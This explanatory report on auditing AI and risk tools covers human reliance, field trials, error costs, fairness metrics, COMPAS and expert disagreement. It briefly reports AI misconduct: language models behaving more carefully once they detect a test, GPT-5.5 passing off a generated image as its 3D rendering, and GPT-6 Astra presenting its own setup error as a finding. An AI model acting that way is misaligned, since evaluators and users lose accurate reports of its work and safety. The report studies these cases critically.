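Selective reliance can also change the result of a fairness audit. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is an algorithm that helps child-welfare workers in a Pennsylvania county decide which reported families to investigate. The table shows corrected figures from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, which used better data from the county to repeat the calculations in their original 2022 study of the tool.

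| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

An auditor who tested only the tool would have reported a gap of 17.9 points, but the gap in actual decisions was 7.1 points. This smaller gap was also close to the gap before the county introduced the tool, although other changes in the county could have affected that comparison.

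The 17.9-point gap assumes that, if the tool made decisions alone, every child it labelled high-risk would be investigated. That rule would have led to more investigations in both groups than the workers carried out, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap. The county never let the tool decide alone, so there is no real cut-off to use instead.

The original analysis had put the gaps at 20 and 9 points, so the main finding still held with the new data. But the tool alone, which had first appeared more accurate than the workers who used it (51.0% against 46.5%), appeared less accurate after the correction (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The comparison is difficult because an investigation can itself affect the outcome that the tool predicts, and because the workers do not regard that outcome as the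 right measure of a good decision.

Human discretion doesn't always reduce disparities. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), another study of child-welfare screening, reported no racial difference in workers' willingness to follow recommendations that would have made existing disparities worse. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites a study of a Kentucky tool that advised judges on pretrial release. Judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities in release grew. Auditing only the tool would have missed this harm in Kentucky and overstated the harm in Allegheny.

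### A risk tool that judges ignored

Pruss's own study is about a tool that had almost no effect. Since July 2020, Pennsylvania has given judges a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which uses factors such as age and prior convictions to estimate the risk that a defendant will be convicted again within three years of release. Judges don't see the score. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, the tool shows them the words "Additional Information" to suggest that they order a background report before sentencing. Officials hoped this would help judges identify candidates for alternative sentences.

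Pruss interviewed 23 people, including 15 judges from five counties, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the risk assessment tool. Some called it "useless" or "a waste of time", and even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised it. Pruss attributes this mainly to how the courts were organised. Counties had their own habits about when to order reports, officials had removed much of the tool's content in response to public criticism, and information about the tool was poorly communicated to judges.

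Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview. Those who agreed were probably more familiar with risk tools than the average judge, which makes their lack of interest more telling. The state sentencing commission also found in its initial data analysis that the tool had not affected sentencing.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had audited the tool in 2019, before its introduction. They examined its validity, accuracy and fairness. Assuming that judges would always follow the tool, they projected that counties would order reports at more consistent rates. Because the judges did not use the tool, that projection is meaningless, and Harvey and colleagues conclude that audits of the tool are meaningless too. But the researchers also found that a component for predicting violent crime produced too many false positives, and the commission decided not to deploy it. A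 technical audit can therefore keep a faulty component out of use even if it can't predict what people will do with the rest.

### A trial that measured the outcome

The most direct way to learn what a tool does in use is to give it to some decision-makers at random and compare the results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) did this in a US child-protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Workers could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

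Grimon and Mills then linked the cases to hospital records. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. Workers with the tool shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm. They were not simply following the score, since they did not increase investigations of children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool saved them time searching a family's history and let them pay more attention to information the tool lacked, such as recent changes in the family's circumstances.

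A test of the score's accuracy could not have revealed this benefit, because much of it came from cases in which workers used their own knowledge. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This evidence is weaker because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided by itself, so they had to model its results. Their estimates also suggest that the tool halved disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income, but these differences were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

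### Changes after the test, and models that recognise it

A snapshot audit becomes less useful when the vendor updates the tool or people change how they respond to it. Recruiters who have seen several good shortlists may stop checking them, and applicants may learn which phrases raise their ranking. A result with high ecological validity in January can therefore be out of date by June, even if the product's name and version number are the same.

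Testing can also change how a system behaves. A language model may notice signs that a situation is artificial, such as an invented company, a multiple-choice format or an unusually convenient opportunity to break a rule. If it then behaves more carefully than it would with a real user, the auditor will overestimate its safety. Volkswagen's diesel cars posed a similar problem, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, and can compare the results with records of ordinary use.

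### Real freelance projects as a test

The Remote Labor Index is closer to real use because its tasks come from paid work. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale assembled freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including floor plans, animated advertisements, 3D models and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects for which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

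The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better software around the models probably contributed to the increase. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in the strongest commercial agent software for its family and gave it a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the project reached its budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5). Each project could take up to 24 hours. A company that uses the same model with a cheaper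 set-up would probably get a lower rate.

The index depends on human evaluators, who are expensive, so its developers also built an automated judge. They calibrated it on four earlier models, for which it matched the human verdicts on average. It then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9% and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, whereas the human evaluators had found 6.3% and 8.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows why an automated judge might be fooled. For a bathroom redesign, the model submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its own 3D model, which was malformed, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did (ρ = 0.90), so it can help to track progress but not to establish how much work a model can do.

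The automation rate is closer to a measure of usefulness than most benchmark scores, but it relies on evaluators to judge the work in place of clients. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Success rates on the index do not fall as the time a human needs goes up, so an employer can't assume that AI will manage even the short jobs.

### Do better benchmark scores mean better work?

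General benchmarks seem to indicate which of the leading models will do better on real projects. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave scores of 169 for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the newsletter's issue of 11 November 2026 gave 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The three models rank in the same order on the Remote Labor Index, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 again about level. However, the five-point difference on the Capabilities Index corresponds to roughly a doubling on the Remote Labor Index, which nobody could have inferred from the benchmark scores alone. Three models are also too few to establish a general relationship.

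Epoch AI has also compared models with its own employees. It gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

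Newer models still show a gap between test results and performance in actual use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. A benchmark can therefore show which available model is best without showing that it is good enough for the job.

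Epoch's test may make the models look less useful than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, its average will understate how much of the job they can take over. The sample is also small and comes from one organisation with its own standards.

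For older and mostly smaller models, even the ranking may be unreliable. Roig tested 35 model configurations on office tasks, such as extracting figures from spreadsheets and databases, and found that traditional benchmark rankings predicted the results poorly. Newer generations of the Llama and Qwen models did not always beat their predecessors. But Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, the company behind the alternative benchmark he proposes, and his tasks are also artificial, built from 19 question templates filled with randomised data. The results show that the two kinds of test rank models differently, but not which better predicts performance in a real office.

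### Testing in the field

Field testing means observing a system while people use it for their own purposes, or in conditions close to that. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines it with laboratory methods in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, launched in 2024. ARIA has three levels. Model testing checks whether a system has the abilities its developer claims, red-teaming involves people trying to make it fail, and field testing examines its effects in regular use. If a safeguard works in model testing but fails in the field, the auditor knows to look at the users and the surrounding software.

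Auditors can do some of this more cheaply with simulated users, provided they compare them with real ones. In the chatbot study by Wang and colleagues, simulations based on user descriptions produced more varied recommendations than real people received, while the other simulations produced less varied ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers calibrate such simulations with field data and that companies share anonymised or synthetic user profiles to help them do so. Their survey of real people was itself only partly realistic, because participants pasted in questions the researchers had written.

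Language models are not yet a good substitute for asking users what they think. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports a test with personalised research assistants, which search for sources and write a report tailored to the user. The researchers grouped each output that a user had disliked with two that the same user had liked, then used four language models to predict the user's verdicts. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would be right two times out of three. More elaborate engineering might improve the predictions, but an auditor would still need real users to check whether it had.

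For the applicant-ranking tool, a field test could resemble the child-protection trial. The employer would randomly assign vacancies so that recruiters see the ranking for some and an unranked list for others. The auditor would record whom the recruiters invite, how often they depart from the ranking, and whether they do so equally often for women and men. The auditor could also interview recruiters to find out whether they open the ranking at all. The auditors of Pennsylvania's sentencing tool could have asked judges the same question about that tool before projecting its effects.

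Such a trial is slow, needs the employer's cooperation and exposes real applicants to a tool that may treat them unfairly. The auditor should therefore first test the tool on past or invented applications and fix any obvious faults. During the trial, the employer can limit the harm by having a second recruiter review a sample of the rejected applications, which would also show how many qualified people the tool had ranked too low.

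## How should a metric be chosen for a particular decision?

Even a careful field trial produces several metrics, and a different tool can score best on each. Suppose a hospital wants software that flags patients with a dangerous infection. It tries two tools on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the infection.

| | Missed infections | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 5 | 100 | 89.5% |
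| Tool Y | 20 | 20 | 96% |

Tool Y has the higher accuracy, but accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. A false alarm might mean an unnecessary blood test, while a miss might mean days without treatment. If the hospital judges a miss to be ten times as bad as a false alarm, tool X is the better choice, because its 5 misses and 100 false alarms give a weighted total of 150 (5 × 10 + 100), while tool Y's 20 misses and 20 false alarms give 220 (20 × 10 + 20).

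The hospital only needs to judge whether a miss is more than about 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is, tool X is better, because it avoids 15 misses while raising 80 extra false alarms (80 / 15 ≈ 5.3). Even this can be hard to settle. For tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a miss is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. With the error counts above, tool Y would be better at the low estimate and tool X at the high one.

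### Expected cost

The general formula for the average cost of a tool's errors is:

expected cost per case = (cost of a miss × p × FNR) + (cost of a false alarm × (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of cases that are truly positive. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. For tool X, the formula gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.9 × 0.111, or 0.15 units per patient, which matches the 150 units per 1,000 patients.

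The base rate matters as much as how bad each error is. Suppose a clinic uses the same tools, with the same error rates, but only 2% of its patients have the infection. Tool X's errors would cause about 119 units of harm per 1,000 patients and tool Y's about 62, because there are few infections to miss and many healthy people who could get a false alarm. The hospital and the clinic should therefore buy different tools, even if they agree on how bad each error is.

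They may also disagree about whose losses to count. When the applicant-ranking tool shortlists someone unqualified, the employer pays for a wasted interview. When it rejects someone qualified, much of the loss falls on the applicant, and the employer may never notice. An auditor who estimates these losses from the employer's accounts will therefore tend to underrate wrongful rejections.

### Choosing a threshold

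Many tools produce a probability and leave the user to decide how high it must be before acting. Lowering this threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, so tools X and Y could be the same software set to different thresholds.

If a patient has probability q of being infected, ignoring the patient has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss). Flagging the patient costs (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when:

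q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. An accuracy figure that the vendor calculated at a 50% threshold would be of little use to this hospital. The rule also assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that the hospital can act on every flag. If it has only 50 isolation beds, it will fill them with the 50 highest-scoring patients, and the useful metric is the share of those 50 who are infected.

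Researchers rarely start from the consequences of errors when they choose a metric. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to help review papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability). Papers at the third, a health conference, favoured AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks positive cases above negative ones. AUC is not tied to a threshold, so it cannot show how many patients a hospital would miss at a threshold of 9%.

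The paper argues for wider use of the Brier score, which fewer than 15% of the papers reported. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, and the user sets the best threshold for each c, then the average cost over all values of c from 0 to 1 is half the Brier score. This makes the score a reasonable choice for a vendor whose customers have very different costs. A hospital that knows its own costs should use them, since the Brier score would also average in situations the hospital will never face.

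### Comparing groups

Expected cost adds up errors regardless of who suffers them. To check whether a tool treats groups differently, auditors mostly use one of four comparisons, shown here for the applicant-ranking tool.

| Comparison | What should be equal for women and men | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Share of all applicants whom the tool shortlists | Statistical parity, demographic parity |
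| Error rates | False positive rate and false negative rate | Error rate balance, equalized odds |
| Precision | Share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified | Predictive parity |
| Calibration | Share of qualified applicants among those with the same score | Freedom from predictive bias |

"Equal opportunity", a weaker version of equal error rates, requires only that qualified members of each group have the same chance of selection. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns against applying any of these definitions mechanically in medicine, because patient populations and the consequences of errors vary between settings.

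A tool can be calibrated and still have unequal precision across groups. Suppose that, among both women and men, 60% of applicants with a middling score and 90% of those with a top score are qualified, so the tool is calibrated. The employer shortlists both bands. If 80 of 100 shortlisted women have the middling score and 20 have the top score, 66% of them are qualified. If the proportions are reversed for men, 84% of the shortlisted men are qualified.

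Selection rates have the practical advantage that an auditor can calculate them without ground truth. The other comparisons require knowing who was qualified, and employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. It comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if special recruitment made the group's applicants atypical, or if the gap rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. For example, if an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women,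 the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would have closed the gap.

The agencies also look first at the whole selection process, and if it has no adverse impact overall, they usually don't examine each component. A ranking tool with a low ratio could therefore go unexamined because a later interview stage made up for it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios for some automated hiring tools but sets no minimum ratio.

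A ratio can also differ greatly depending on which outcome the auditor counts. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a test, the impact ratio is 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the second group fails five times as often (10% against 2%). Where nearly everyone passes, the four-fifths rule will miss large differences in rejection rates.

### Why a tool can pass one test and fail another

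It might seem that a fair tool should satisfy all of these comparisons. Chouldechova showed that this is usually impossible if the base rates differ between groups, using an identity that holds for any tool making yes-or-no decisions:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision. As before, p is the base rate, which here is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.

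The identity follows from counting applicants. Out of N applicants, pN are qualified, and the tool correctly shortlists pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These true positives make up a share PPV of the shortlist, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying this ratio by the number of true positives gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

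If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, p/(1 − p) is the only term on the right that differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
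| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The tool has the same precision in both groups, and qualified applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted. But an unqualified member of group A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as an unqualified member of group B. The impact ratio for group B is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, far below the four-fifths threshold. The vendor and a critic could each publish a correct audit and reach opposite conclusions by choosing different metrics.

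Adjusting the tool to pass the four-fifths rule would make it fail on other metrics. If group A's selection rate stayed at 50%, the tool would have to shortlist 400 people from group B, at most 200 of whom would be qualified, so precision for that group could not exceed 50%. The employer could instead keep group B's shortlist as it is and cut group A's to 250, but then at least half of group A's 500 qualified applicants would not be shortlisted.

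### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score.

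Northpointe replied that COMPAS had equal precision, meaning that defendants it labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Flores and colleagues argued that the right test was calibration, which COMPAS also passed.

Chouldechova examined ProPublica's published records on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida, including whether they reoffended within two years. Both sides were right about their own metric. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had equal precision for the two groups at high-risk cut-offs of 4 or more, but its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cut-offs. Some critics had objected that ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low and that 7 would be more suitable, but the error rates still differed considerably at 7.

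The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the identity would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high. Much of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore be expected from any tool with equal precision in this population. That does not make the gap harmless. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also notes that "reoffending" in such data means a new arrest. Arrests depend on policing as well as behaviour, so if police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is measurement error.

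### When the conflict disappears

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without assuming a cut-off. They considered three properties. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people who score 30% turn out positive. People who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out negative. They showed that scores can have all three properties only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies to scores from any source, so replacing the tool with human judges would not avoid the problem.

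Both exceptions have limits. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions but do not guarantee it. A tool that gives everybody the same score would satisfy them, but it would be useless for choosing between people. Perfect prediction removes the conflict between calibration and error rates but not the conflict with selection rates. In the example above, a perfect tool would shortlist exactly the qualified applicants, 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so the impact ratio would still be 0.4.

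The metrics conflict less when base rates are similar. If 45% of group B were qualified instead of 20%, the same precision and false negative rate would produce a false positive rate of about 16%, compared with 20% in group A, and an impact ratio of 0.9. An auditor who tolerated gaps of up to five percentage points would pass the tool on all of these metrics. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can nearly satisfy all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

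### Ranking the metrics by purpose

When metrics conflict, the purpose of the decision can determine which takes priority. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for jobs and university admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. She also shows why unequal error rates matter when a high-risk label leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose the label adds 24 months to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 40% in one group and 20% in another. Among people who would not have reoffended, members of the first group serve on average 4.8 months longer than members of the second (24 × 0.2). If the label leads to extra support instead, as with a tool that US federal courts use for people under supervision after conviction, the same gap does much less harm.

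Calibration has a different justification. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for the other, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. This is a good reason to require calibration of any score that a person will interpret, but it does not show that calibration is enough.

US employment guidelines rank the metrics by applying them at different stages. A selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance by showing that its results predict job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The tool in the table has an impact ratio of 0.4, so the employer would have to validate it. Its 80% precision would help show validity if "qualified" reflected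 what the job requires.

The federal government is moving to abandon these guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. In announcing the opinion, the Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

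Rescission would remove the EEOC's version of the four-fifths rule but not the law behind it. As the National Law Review explains, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still use the statute to challenge a procedure with a disparate impact, and employers could still defend the procedure as job-related and necessary for the business. Employers would, however, lose the official method for proving that defence. An auditor who uses 0.8 as an acceptance criterion should explain why it suits the case, because federal endorsement may soon end.

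### Predicting the wrong thing

All of these metrics compare a tool's output with a recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor stand-in for what the decision is about, a tool can do well on every metric and still cause harm.

The standard example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care programmes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used predicted health care costs as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

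Comparing prediction errors would not have revealed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who accepted cost as ground truth could have reported equal accuracy and stopped there. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because the programmes had limited places, the algorithm's task was to find the patients who would benefit most from additional care. Cost was only a proxy for that benefit.

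*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further and argues that a conventional check of construct validity would have cleared the algorithm, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That holds only if the auditor treats cost as a measure of care used. If cost is supposed to measure need, the conventional check compares it with other signs of illness, separately for each group. Obermeyer and colleagues did essentially this and found that cost was not a valid measure of need.

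The size of the effect may not carry over to other hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. But their abstract calls the algorithm typical of an industry-wide approach, and the mechanism could arise wherever groups have unequal access to care. It can also arise in hiring. If a vendor trains the ranking tool to predict which applicants past managers invited, the tool may learn the managers' prejudices, and an audit that uses the same invitations as ground truth will count the prejudiced decisions as correct.

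An auditor can look for this problem by comparing several possible targets. The study of racial biases in health care data used a method called AEquity to compare three candidate outcomes: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. It reports that 1,024 patient records, half from Black and half from white patients, were enough to identify the least biased outcome, though they made up only 3% of the available data. The auditor must still propose the candidates, which requires knowing what the programme is for.

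### Metrics for generative models

Choosing a metric is harder when a language model writes text, because the output is often neither right nor wrong and a person acts on it later. Researchers' existing metrics for that type of text, which auditors are tempted to use, may not reflect the decisions that follow. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) tested this with a model that summarised résumés for a social worker's job, so that a hiring manager could decide whom to interview. Summaries are commonly scored with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference text. Equal ROUGE scores across demographic groups did not correspond to equal rates of selection for interview.

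The mismatch is unsurprising, since a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still leave out the applicant's most relevant job. The experiment shows that a fairness claim based on ROUGE needs separate evidence about decisions. Because it was a demonstration and not a realistic simulation of hiring, it can't show how large the mismatch would be for an actual employer. The paper also warns that if regulators do not specify how to test for discrimination, companies can pick the metric that makes their model look fairest.

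*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) builds its metrics around the steps of a hiring process. Its researchers interviewed companies that use language models for recruitment, then modelled a system that retrieves the résumés most similar to a job advertisement and summarises them. Their "exclusion" metric measures how changes to a résumé affect its similarity to the advertisement, and therefore its rank in retrieval. Their "invariance violations" metric measures systematic differences in the generated summaries. Exclusion is closer to the decision, because an applicant whom the system never retrieves has no chance of an interview, whereas a difference between summaries matters only if it changes what recruiters do.

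When a language model scores applicants directly, the older metrics apply again. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared such models with a hiring tool called Match Score on about 10,000 records. It reported AUC and two other measures of accuracy, alongside the lowest impact ratio by gender, race and combinations of the two. Reporting both accuracy and impact ratios is useful because a model could reach a perfect impact ratio by choosing at random.

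These choices still involve judgements about the decision. F1, one of the accuracy measures, combines precision with the share of positive cases that the model finds. F1 would be 0.64 for infection tool X and 0.80 for tool Y, so a hospital that chose by F1 would pick tool Y even if it considered a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. The impact ratios in the study compare the shares of each group that score above the median, which suits an employer who advances half of all applicants. For an employer who interviews only the top 5%, the auditor should recalculate the ratios at that cut-off.

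## How can a system be audited when no metric or correct answer is agreed?

Error rates and precision compare a system's outputs with ground truth, which is sometimes unavailable. Psychiatrists may disagree about whether a chatbot gave a suicidal user a good reply, and no later event will show who was right. The auditor then needs a substitute for ground truth. In other cases the correct answer is clear, but auditors measure errors differently. Anyone can replay a recording to check what a speaker said, yet two auditors may report different error rates for the same transcript because only one counts a missing "um" as a mistake. To prevent this, the auditor needs to define the measure exactly before the test.

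### Checks that need no correct answer

When no metric or correct answer is agreed, the simplest check is for repeatability. Suppose a hiring tool infers personality from CVs and gives the same CV 8 out of 10 for conscientiousness on Monday and 4 on Tuesday. At least one score must be wrong, even if nobody knows how conscientious the applicant is. Passing this check proves little, because a tool that gave everybody a 5 would be perfectly repeatable.

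The auditor can also change something that should not matter and check whether the output changes. Harvey and colleagues cite an audit of AI personality prediction in hiring by Rhea and colleagues, whose title lists résumé format and LinkedIn URLs among the "unexpected influences". The auditor only needs to know that two outputs should be the same, not what they should be. But it can be hard to agree on what is irrelevant. The file format of a CV clearly is, but an employer and an applicant may disagree about a career break. A tool can also ignore everything irrelevant and still give the wrong weight to the relevant factors.

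An auditor can also check parity between groups, such as equal selection rates for women and men, without ground truth. A gap shows the auditor where to look but may reflect a real difference between the applicants. Harvey and colleagues conclude that neither parity nor repeatability fully establishes whether a system measures what it is supposed to measure.

An auditor can also compare the system with current human practice. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites earlier work recommending this when the reference standard is subjective. The auditor then reports how often the system agrees with experts and how often experts agree with each other, without calling either figure accuracy. HealthBench, a benchmark of AI answers to health questions, makes this comparison for the language model that grades the answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*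 (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) notes that agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. The model may therefore grade about as well as another physician would. But where physicians agree only 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question, matching them is weak evidence that the model grades well.

### Expert labels and Cohen's kappa

Auditors often treat expert opinion as ground truth. They should then report how well the experts agreed, corrected for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

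κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians independently read the notes on 100 patients and decide who needs urgent care.

| | Clinician B: urgent | Clinician B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: urgent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clinician A: not urgent | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two clinicians agree on 80 of the 100 patients. Each calls half of the patients urgent, so if they had assigned these labels at random, both would say "urgent" for 25% of patients (0.5 × 0.5) and "not urgent" for another 25%, making chance agreement 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, which means the clinicians achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

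An agreement rate of 80% means less when raters would often agree by chance. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they put most criteria in the normative class, so they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance. A version of kappa for more than two raters, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.43.

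Clinicians who trained at the same hospital may make the same mistakes, so their labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. A low kappa shows that there is a problem with treating the labels as fact, but does not identify the problem.

### Why experts disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement among 186 physicians, who made 60,896 judgements about whether an AI answer met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

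Strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to disagreement over particular cases, but that share must also include real differences in quality between the answers.

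The study's most useful finding for auditors is that the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when it contained no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Auditors can therefore prevent some disagreement by writing more complete test cases, though probably not much, since this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

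In mental health, ratings seem to depend more on which expert gives them. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors, using five-point scales and a shared rubric. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. On one factor, the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about replies on ADHD.

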